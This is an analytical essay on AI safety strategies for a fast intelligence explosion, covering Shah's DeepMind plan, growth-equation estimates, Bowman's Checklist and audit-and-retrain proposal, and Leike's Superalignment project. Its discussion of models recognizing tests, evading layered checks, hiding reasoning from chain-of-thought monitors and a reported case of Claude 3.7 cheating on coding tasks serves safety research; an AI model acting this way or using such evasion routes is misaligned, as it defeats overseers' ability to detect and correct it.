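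Shah guessed that AI might need another decade to match human AI researchers, and thought there was a decent chance that the explosion would then take five to ten years. Others at the company expect important milestones sooner. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Shane Legg, who also worked on the strategy, still gives a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028.

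The expectation of several years matters for the rest of Shah's plan because he tends to describe the plan in calendar time. He usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and thinks it hubris to claim to have identified every problem that superintelligence will bring. If his team weren't ready for a problem it saw coming, the company could slow down, pause or talk to governments. At today's pace, developers go through many generations of models in five years, but in a fast takeoff they could go through as many in months.

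The same goes for his view of evaluations. Shah sees little need to test every model for dangerous abilities just before release. He argues that if the company sets its alarm thresholds well below the level of real danger, a test of the previous model or one from a month ago is good enough, because capability won't have jumped since then. That works only if the margin covers the progress made since the test, so a faster takeoff requires wider margins or more frequent tests.

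He makes an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which depends on details of its later training. He thinks small changes there could have large effects, so alignment could suddenly get worse from one model to the next even as capability rose smoothly. Where a safety case depends on a model not having bad intentions, he would test that model itself before release.

### What researchers can learn before it matters

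Shah expects people to see many of the problems in advance. Researchers can already work on overseeing AI that knows more than they do and on understanding what happens inside a model. He grants that these methods must still work once AI can seize power, even if a misaligned system has behaved well until then. He told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no convincing argument that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome. One reason is that developers train AI on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, which he thinks would more naturally teach it to cheat within that time than to plan a takeover.

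Unlike many optimists, Shah drew little reassurance from how helpful and easy to steer today's models are. He became worried because people might be unable to judge a superhuman AI's arguments or follow its reasoning, and at the time of the interview he thought models weren't yet capable enough to pose those problems. He was equally unimpressed by most demonstrations of models scheming, which looked to him more like role-play or arguably aligned behaviour.

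This position creates a difficulty for someone who plans to learn by experiment. If tests become informative only when AI approaches or exceeds human ability, the best evidence will arrive at about the time AI can take over research. The gradual takeoff Shah describes would leave years to use that evidence, but a takeoff lasting months might not leave enough time. The founder of the nonprofit Resolution, whom Reed interviewed in June 2026, also expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

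One of Shah's forecasts is already in some doubt. Today's models do hard reasoning partly by writing out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of deception. Shah argued that this would last because the transformer, the usual design of language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing something down. The same design makes training on vast amounts of text efficient, so developers have a reason to keep it. His median estimate was that this monitoring would stay useful for another four or five years.

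Nine months after the recording, Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan published *The case for reasoning transparency* with the new DeepMind Institute. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed a Financial Times report in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they saw a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, an OpenAI model. They thought developers could keep building stronger models if they designed them to be transparent, but that competition might weaken the incentive to design them that way. The decline doesn't mean monitoring is over, and the forecast may still turn out right. But Shah had already said his team was planning for what to do after monitoring ends, and it may have less time to plan than he expected.

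### Who would apply the brake

Shah expresses more confidence about automating alignment research than the 2025 strategy does. He described ordinary alignment research as finding what goes wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few models, and fixing it with standard machine-learning methods. He told 80,000 Hours that this is so similar to capability research that AI able to speed up one should be able to speed up the other, provided the company spends the computing power on it. He sees large differences between the two today but expects them to shrink, so he would rather adapt when the time comes than prepare much now.

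He worries more about governance, because he doubts that governments would be willing to use AI to speed up their work, even if it could. If he is right, the technical part of the correction cycle could keep pace with capability while public decisions fell further behind.

That relies a good deal on the company slowing itself down, and nothing in either interview guarantees that it would. Shah's team advises on releases but can't veto them, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. Shah describes developers as well-meaning rather than adversarial, but able to make only a few safety changes at a time because every change to a model can interfere with dozens of other requirements.

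Shah also opposes binding public commitments, partly because good practice changes. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to train models on more alignment research so that AI could help with it. Now they would rather filter much of that material out, but a company that had promised to include it would be obliged to keep including it. He also thinks such promises don't bind companies in practice. He said Anthropic had used strong language in its first safety policy and softened it later. Wiblin added that Shah was speaking before the third version, which mostly dropped the word "commitment".

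Shah would prefer outside auditors who have real access to the company and know enough to judge what it does. This is a sensible way to handle a changing field, but it works less well when research accelerates, because he wants auditors to spend a lot of time on details and a fast takeoff would leave them little. A rule fixed in advance may be crude, as he says, but nobody has to work it out during the weeks when a company has the most to lose by stopping.

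Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 and explained why in a post the following month. He believes recent incidents showed that AI systems are clearly not aligned enough to start recursive self-improvement safely, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*. The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes his call to pace development so that "capabilities don't outrun our ability to align models". Engels now works at METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where he plans to study whether current safeguards are sufficient.

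## Estimates of how many years could be compressed into one

Shah and Davidson expect the same feedback loop, but Shah thinks the resulting explosion could well take five to ten years, while Davidson expected it to take less than one. To quantify such differences, researchers use an equation from economics that relates research effort to technical progress. The equation is simple, but the data for it are poor, and modest changes to the inputs can change the predicted result from an explosion to a slowdown.

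### The growth equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology and t is time, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of A. For AI, A can stand for software efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much AI work of the same quality. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how much a bigger research effort speeds up progress at any given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if λ is 1, but adds less if λ is lower, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as A rises, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

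While people do the research, I depends on hiring. Once AI does it on fixed hardware, I depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Putting a constant multiple of A in place of I gives

dA/dt = k × A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1,

and k collects the constants. Growth speeds up if γ is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. This is the same as saying that the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

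Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, and each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 30 months. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the previous one, and ten doublings take about 22 months. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, then r is 0.83, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the previous one, and ten doublings take about 42 months.

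The value of r shows only whether progress speeds up or slows down, although people often treat r = 1 as the line between a fast takeoff and none. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, r is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 17 months instead of 22. The starting pace matters even more. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take only 14 months at r = 0.83, so a loop that is slowing down can still finish sooner than one that speeds up from a slower start. Software efficiency currently doubles about every eight months, and ten doublings at that rate would take 80 months. Even in the 42-month case, a safety team would lose nearly half its time.

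When r is above 1, the equation also implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is about 45 months in the 22-month example. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord finds that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is impossible if each trip includes a three-month training run. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which would still be fast enough to disrupt a six-month correction cycle.

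### What past software progress says about r

Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They worked out how much less computing power each new version needed to play equally well, and measured research input by the number of test runs per day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The difference from 1 is not statistically significant.

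Many researchers use a simpler method, estimating r by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so this method puts r at 2.4, almost three times as high as the more complex method does.

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with very broad assumptions about λ and β and updated them using that one rate.

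| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All the central estimates are above 1, but only the logic solvers have a range entirely above 1. Counting authors is also a crude measure of research, and Erdil and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to this choice. They could barely show that the usual measure of research input had any effect on productivity in the whole US economy.

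More recent estimates for AI are similar. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their figure of five weeks for a year's progress comes from this calculation.

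On this evidence, r is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it, at least for AI software. But the software estimate with the best data is also the lowest, and it isn't clear how far results from chess engines apply to language models.

### From r to years of progress

In a 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They ran a simulation many times, varying three main inputs whose values are uncertain: how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

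These are years of overall progress at recent rates, including progress from hardware, although software alone has to produce the gain. According to figures Shah and colleagues cite, better software and more computing power together multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. Three years of progress would therefore be a gain of about 1,300-fold, which requires slightly more than ten doublings of software efficiency. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a company could complete these doublings in a year if the first took about a month and a half, roughly a fifth of the time a doubling takes today.

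Ten years of progress is a gain of about 26 billion-fold, or 35 doublings. From the same starting pace, those doublings would take around 20 months, with the last 25 taking only nine. So the ten-year forecast depends heavily on whether software can improve that much at all, unlike the three-year forecast, which depends mainly on the starting pace.

The limit is also the input with the least evidence. One of the paper's authors wrote in a comment that they had asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the answers. The author called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that a reader could reasonably use a much wider range, which would give more probability to very dramatic explosions.

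Other forecasters gave much lower odds in August 2025, when METR asked how likely the growth of effective computing power was to speed up threefold by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave it 8%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this result as evidence that acceleration is a real possibility. Someone who doubts that AI research will be automated before 2029 could accept both these odds and the forecast by Davidson and Houlden, who assume that AI has already automated the research.

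Since then, several people have predicted that it will. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, report tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further and wrote in the title of a November 2026 update that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

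### The computing-power objection

The growth equation has researchers as its only input and leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, more thinking can largely replace computing power, for instance by helping a company choose better experiments, and an explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware caps research effort, however many researchers the company adds. Growth could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then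 have caused an explosion on their own.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period. If a company responds by using a lot more computing power per researcher, one can probably substitute for the other. This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

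However, the models also grew, so an experiment near the scale of the best current model took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of these experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments. The same data therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether the analysis uses raw computing power or the number of large experiments.

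The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no regular figures for how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

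The main reply is that researchers may not need experiments near the frontier. If a test at a thousandth of the scale predicts what will happen at full scale, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-scale test would use. Whitfill and Wu include this ratio of full scale to test scale in their model but keep it constant. If AIs were better than human researchers at learning from small tests, the ratio would rise, and so would the ceiling on research. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concludes that there are possible workarounds for both expensive experiments and the months it takes to train a new model.

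Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but that such experiments may be a poor guide to what works in ever larger models, and they regard the question as open. Elsewhere they observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers a tenth as fast, and take this as a reason to expect a large gain from more and faster ones. This doesn't answer the objection, because if research needs both people and experiments, progress could slow greatly with fewer researchers and still gain little from adding more than the experiments can keep busy.

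Fixed hardware may also limit the finished models. Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 results, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, show that better algorithms for the first stage of training produced gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some new algorithms evidently help only with more computing power. In an extreme case, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms and have to wait for the hardware to use them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation: researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because companies kept increasing the scale. If the hardware stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work without more of it.

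The hardware won't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns money that can buy more chips. More chips would loosen the limit on experiments, but more slowly than software can improve, because somebody has to manufacture them. Even if σ is below 1, progress might accelerate well beyond today's pace before reaching the limit. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that ten years of progress could fit into one, but a weaker reason to doubt that three could.

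Tasks that AI can't do could have a similar effect. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and treats research as a set of tasks that depend on each other. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI is of limited use if the remaining human tasks delay the rest of the research, so how quickly AI learns to do those tasks also matters.

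### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now. They ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must be above 1:

- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort;
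- the amount by which more capable AI increases research effort;
- the amount by which better algorithms increase AI capability.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate sets the return to research at 1. It measures capability with Epoch AI's index, and the data suggest that the index rises about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

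To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

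Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Total research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity, because it depends on computing power too. Both are reasons to think the real figure is lower than 9%.

Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9% is an average, so the recent figure may be higher. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the gain per point would have risen from about 6% to 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold may also be lower. In one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold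 would fall to about 7%.

They also calculate the return to research by dividing one growth rate by another, the method that badly overstated r for Stockfish. If it overstates the return for AI too, the real threshold is higher than 15%. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose", describe it as a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The result makes a self-sustaining explosion in mid-2026 look unlikely, but it is too rough to show how far away one is.

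A fast takeoff may be possible even below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Above that threshold, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips, but companies are adding both. A large initial speed-up could also use up a safety team's time before the effect faded, as in the example with r = 0.83.

### Reasons to expect only a spurt

Several people who work closely with AI systems doubt that today's AI contributions to research will lead to runaway progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models; Ryan Greenblatt, who does experimental safety research at Redwood Research; and the mathematician Terence Tao. All four have observed that AI agents can contribute to advanced research on their own but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. The paper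 models an AI agent that improves an algorithm as a robot that picks apples. Once the robot has taken the apples within its reach, its contribution falls off quickly.

This doubt is about what AI can do now, so someone can share it and still expect an explosion once AI is more capable. Shah's doubts are about how fast the explosion would be.

Cunningham and colleagues show how easy gains could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free cuts the total by only half. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with inventing a new kind of model.

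For the same reason, they think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities such as mathematics and software than in everything at once. Chan and colleagues think this could give society more time to respond. It is less reassuring for alignment researchers, because the fuzzy tasks they need help with would be among the last to speed up.

Much of this disagreement is about facts that AI companies could supply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, though they recognize this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

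## Sam Bowman's plan for the period before AI does the research

If several years of AI progress might soon happen in one, safety researchers have a reason to finish as much work as they can beforehand. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is a plan for doing so. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but he presented the plan as his own best guess, not a company commitment. He expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

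Bowman thought that broadly human-level AI, if it is possible at all, would probably arrive this decade. By this he meant AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. It might then speed up research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow "within just a few months or years". He claimed only that all this was plausible enough to plan for.

### What must be finished before each phase ends

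Bowman divides the work into three phases. The first is preparation, before AI reaches human level. In 2024 he placed Anthropic in this phase and expected most of the work to happen during it. By the time AI can do large parts of research, developers must know how to get a lot of useful work out of it without anything going badly wrong. Alignment doesn't have to be perfect at that point, because nobody will trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and people will probably catch bad behaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. As a second layer, Bowman wants monitoring and other safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it.

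Many of the other tasks in this phase have long lead times. Getting an evaluation right takes many attempts, so he wants the tests for each level of danger to be ready when models reach the level below. He would keep a few draft safety cases to see what evidence is missing. He also wants the company to prepare for a pause in development, which in the worst case could threaten its survival. Staying close to the frontier helps set the pace of progress the company is preparing for, but he calls it "perhaps our top priority" in this phase because safety researchers need access to the best models.

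In the second phase, AI is about as capable as people and does much of the alignment research, while people keep enough of an overview to judge how it is going. Before this phase ends, developers need security that can withstand a top-priority attack by the most advanced states. They also need a way to align substantially superhuman AI. For this, Bowman requires them to have "fully, perfectly" solved either the core problems of alignment or a related problem such as corrigibility (an AI letting people correct it and shut it down), although he accepts a good but imperfect solution earlier in the plan.

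The third phase begins when AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman's checklist for it is empty. He thinks that if developers haven't solved the main safety problems by then, they are unlikely to recover from a major error, and that AI would do any remaining safety research better than people could.

### Where the plan expects research to speed up

Bowman expects AI to speed up both capability and safety research considerably in the second phase, but not enough to start an intelligence explosion. The phase would begin gradually and might end abruptly once the speedup became large enough to start one. Developers could therefore have little warning before the deadline for the hardest task on the list.

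Faster research also changes how developers must test their models. In the first phase they can leave a buffer like the margin Shah relies on, but a buffer that covers six months of progress at today's pace lasts only 18 days when progress is 10 times faster. Bowman thinks such buffers will probably become unsustainable. He wants developers to use fast, largely automatic tests to assess every significant advance, including new tricks that users discover. But by then models may be able to recognize a test and plan how to influence its result without writing their reasoning down, which would make the results harder to trust.

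Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether the second phase could go as Bowman describes. He expected AI that can replace human AI researchers to speed up their field more than tenfold, and perhaps thirtyfold. He also saw no special level at which an explosion begins. In his view, an explosion is already happening if progress has accelerated and will keep accelerating, though it might still take several years.

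Greenblatt seems right about Bowman's definition. The second phase makes more sense if it begins earlier, when AI does much of the research but still needs people for some of it. Developers would then have to start handing over alignment work before AI could do all of it.

### Catching misalignment without fully understanding it

In April 2025, Bowman's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, published by Anthropic, proposed a way to align the first automated researchers despite this time pressure. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman again gives his own opinions, though he writes that the idea had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

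Bowman thinks it could easily take many years to understand alignment well enough to predict whether a training method will work. Developers are unlikely to wait that long because of competition, weak regulation and the potential benefits of powerful AI. He expects that existing training methods can align early human-level systems, but thinks they could plausibly fail. He would therefore put most of the effort into noticing and correcting failures.

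Developers start with a model trained on large amounts of text and train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points during this training, they audit the model with many methods at once. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until they find no more signs of misalignment. If they keep failing in the same way, they have to change the plan. They also monitor the model after the company starts using it, and can send it back for diagnosis.

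The checks include examining the model's internal workings, prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant, and giving it staged opportunities to misbehave. Developers can also read its written reasoning, as far as that is informative. Bowman considers none of these methods reliable alone, but he thinks half a dozen, all carefully built, should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early human-level system. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internals or reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities from staged ones while people regularly spot-checked its work.

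To diagnose a failure, researchers can search the training data and logs, test versions saved at different stages of training, and run small experiments. Sometimes the fix is simple, such as changing how an automatic grader scores a coding task. Bowman gives the real example of Claude 3.7, which Anthropic found cheating on coding tasks during training. The flaw was easy to see, but adjusting the training only partly fixed it. Bowman admits that the released model could still be frustrating because it took similar shortcuts.

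His evidence that developers can detect misalignment is also limited. As of April 2025, he had seen essentially no naturally occurring case that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. But nobody would have known to count a misaligned model that passed every test and never showed its misalignment.

### How much several checks add

Suppose a developer has four checks, each of which misses a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, a misaligned model gets past all four checks with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four checks miss exactly the same models, the probability is still 30%, because the last three checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

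Even a small shared weakness matters. Suppose one misaligned model in twenty can recognize tests and evade all four checks, while the checks fail independently on the others. If each check still misses 30% overall, the chance that all four miss a misaligned model is 5.5%, almost seven times as high as with full independence. Adding four more checks with the same weakness and miss rate would only lower it to 5%. The developer would gain more from one check that works on the models that recognize tests.

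Bowman wants researchers to look for weaknesses in the checks by trying to build misaligned models that pass all of them. If they fail, he regards this as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways they didn't try. He would also lose confidence in the whole set of checks if a model clearly misbehaved in a staged situation while its internals looked harmless.

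More checks also raise more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags 10% of aligned models, independently of the others, about a third of aligned models will fail at least one check. Investigating each alarm takes time, and people may stop taking alarms seriously. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that researchers who push hard enough might be able to make any model look misaligned. Bowman would respond to any sign that convinces well-informed experts that a model has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. But he accepts that how deeply a company investigates will depend on the risks its competitors are taking.

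### How many attempts fit

If a developer needs three weeks to diagnose a failure, retrain the model and audit it again, it can make 34 attempts in two years. If progress becomes 10 times faster, two years' worth takes 73 days, which leaves time for only three attempts. Bowman warns that each attempt might mean throwing away much of an expensive training run, in which case three weeks would be optimistic.

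The developer has some control over this deadline. If it waits until the new model passes before using it for research, the model can't speed up the developer's own progress in the meantime. The available time then depends mostly on how far behind its rivals are. A three-month lead would allow four attempts.

Whether that is enough depends on how often an attempt succeeds. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) gives the example of a developer whose attempts produce an aligned model only 10% of the time. If aligned models always pass the four checks and the developer stops at the first model that passes, the results are as follows.

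| How the four checks fail | Misaligned models that pass | Average attempts until a model passes | Chance that this model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 9.3 | 93% |
| One misaligned model in twenty evades all four | 5.5% | 6.7 | 67% |
| All four miss the same models | 30% | 2.7 | 27% |

A developer with time for three attempts has a 29% chance of getting a model that passes good checks, but a 75% chance with the worst checks, because misaligned models pass those easily. A company in a hurry could mistake passing the worst checks for success.

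The plan looks much better if alignment is easier. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, developers need about two attempts on average to get a model that passes the independent checks, and that model is aligned 99% of the time. Bowman says the approach is mainly for cases like this, where alignment is neither trivial nor extremely hard.

### When trying again only finds a model that passes

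Bowman worries that each round of testing and retraining favours models that can evade the checks. He thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of rounds could produce a misaligned model that passes if they have only two or three checks and some bad luck.

MacDermott's example helps explain when this happens. He imagines that 10% of models are aligned and that a test passes 90% of those and 10% of the misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only at the end, discards each model that fails and starts again with another randomly chosen method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many attempts came before it. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, MacDermott thinks the chance probably stays at 10%, because training only teaches misaligned models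 to hide what the test detects.

The cycle Bowman proposes falls between these cases. Researchers use the result of one audit to decide how to train the next model. If they find and remove the real cause of a problem, the next model is more likely to be aligned. If they remove only the symptom that the audit detected, they have done by hand what MacDermott warns against. This mistake is more likely in a short window, because careful diagnosis takes time. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of alignment, and that developers should use some in training and hold others in reserve. Bowman similarly suggests adding new checks late in the process if the process takes many attempts.

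MacDermott's calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A commenter pointed out that they probably aren't, since alignment might be easy enough for many methods to work or so hard that almost none do. Suppose the two cases are equally likely at first, and that half of all attempts succeed in the easy case and none in the hard case. If the four checks all miss the same models, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 53% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after three others fail has only a 16% chance, because the failures are evidence that alignment is hard. If the four checks are independent, the chance falls only from 98% to 88%.

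If earlier attempts repeatedly failed the checks, that is a reason to doubt the model that finally passes, even if nobody trained it to evade them. This is why Bowman's instruction to change the plan after consistent failures matters, but a company with time for only three or four attempts would have little chance to see a pattern.

### Whether security would come too late

Greenblatt's most urgent objection was about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Bowman's standard for early human-level AI is security that would stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers, and he leaves stronger protection for later in the second phase. Greenblatt thought developers would need that stronger protection as soon as AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive.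 He wanted an 80 to 90% chance that the weights would stay safe for two years, even if a state made stealing them a top priority.

A theft at that point could also wipe out the lead that gives a developer time to retrain. Bowman thought his earlier standard was roughly the most a company could meet without heavily disrupting its work. Greenblatt agreed that stronger security would be very disruptive, but he believed a competent company could achieve it with a big effort, for example by cutting its systems off from outside networks and giving up public access to the model. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that the necessary research and development could take five years. If that is roughly right, a company that starts only once AI research accelerates will be far too late.

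### The unexplained middle step

Bowman's plan relies on AI to do the alignment research, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Bowman hadn't explained how this would work or why it would be enough. He compared the plan to that of the underpants gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, who steal underpants and expect a profit but can't explain the step in between. He still thought that a developer who carried out Bowman's plan would be in a vastly better position than one who didn't.

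One commenter found the comparison unfair, since researchers had already built early prototypes of AI that does parts of this work. Another replied that such prototypes resolve little of the disagreement, because skeptics of the approach mostly doubt that it will carry over to far more capable systems.

*Putting up Bumpers* explains how developers might get AI systems they can trust to do research. But Bowman expects the method to start failing once AI is substantially superhuman. Existing training methods would be less likely to align such a system, and it might get around the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. He relies on the AI systems doing the research to find a better method for that stage, and doesn't say what it might be.

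Rohin Shah denies that Google DeepMind's plan is simply to leave alignment research to AI. He compares using AI for this research to hiring people more competent than himself, and mentions the risk of hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. Bowman's checks might show that an AI isn't trying to sabotage the research, but an honest AI can still be wrong about how to align its successor.

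Greenblatt's plan has a similar gap. When someone asked how he would align human-level AI well enough to defer to it, he replied that the main plan was to do huge amounts of research with AI. But he wanted the AI researchers to have more than three years for this work before anyone had to build much smarter systems. Bowman's plan includes no such delay, so the AI researchers might have to find a complete solution within months.

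## Jan Leike's plan to hand alignment research to AI

Bowman leaves aligning superhuman systems to the AI that will be doing the research by then. Jan Leike has argued for this approach since 2022, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His goal was a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. Christiano also expected AI to speed up alignment research, but Leike turned the idea into a project with a team, a budget and a deadline.

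### Four years to align superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align increasingly capable systems.

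The team would train the automated researcher on work that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help people judge it. This is called scalable oversight. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said his team should know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. The AI would then have about a year to solve the part of alignment that nobody knew how to do. Leike chose a four-year deadline partly so that the results would still be useful if AI progressed very quickly. He considered a fast takeoff "reasonably likely" and pointed to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which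 had improved a lot from one week to the next. To keep up, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

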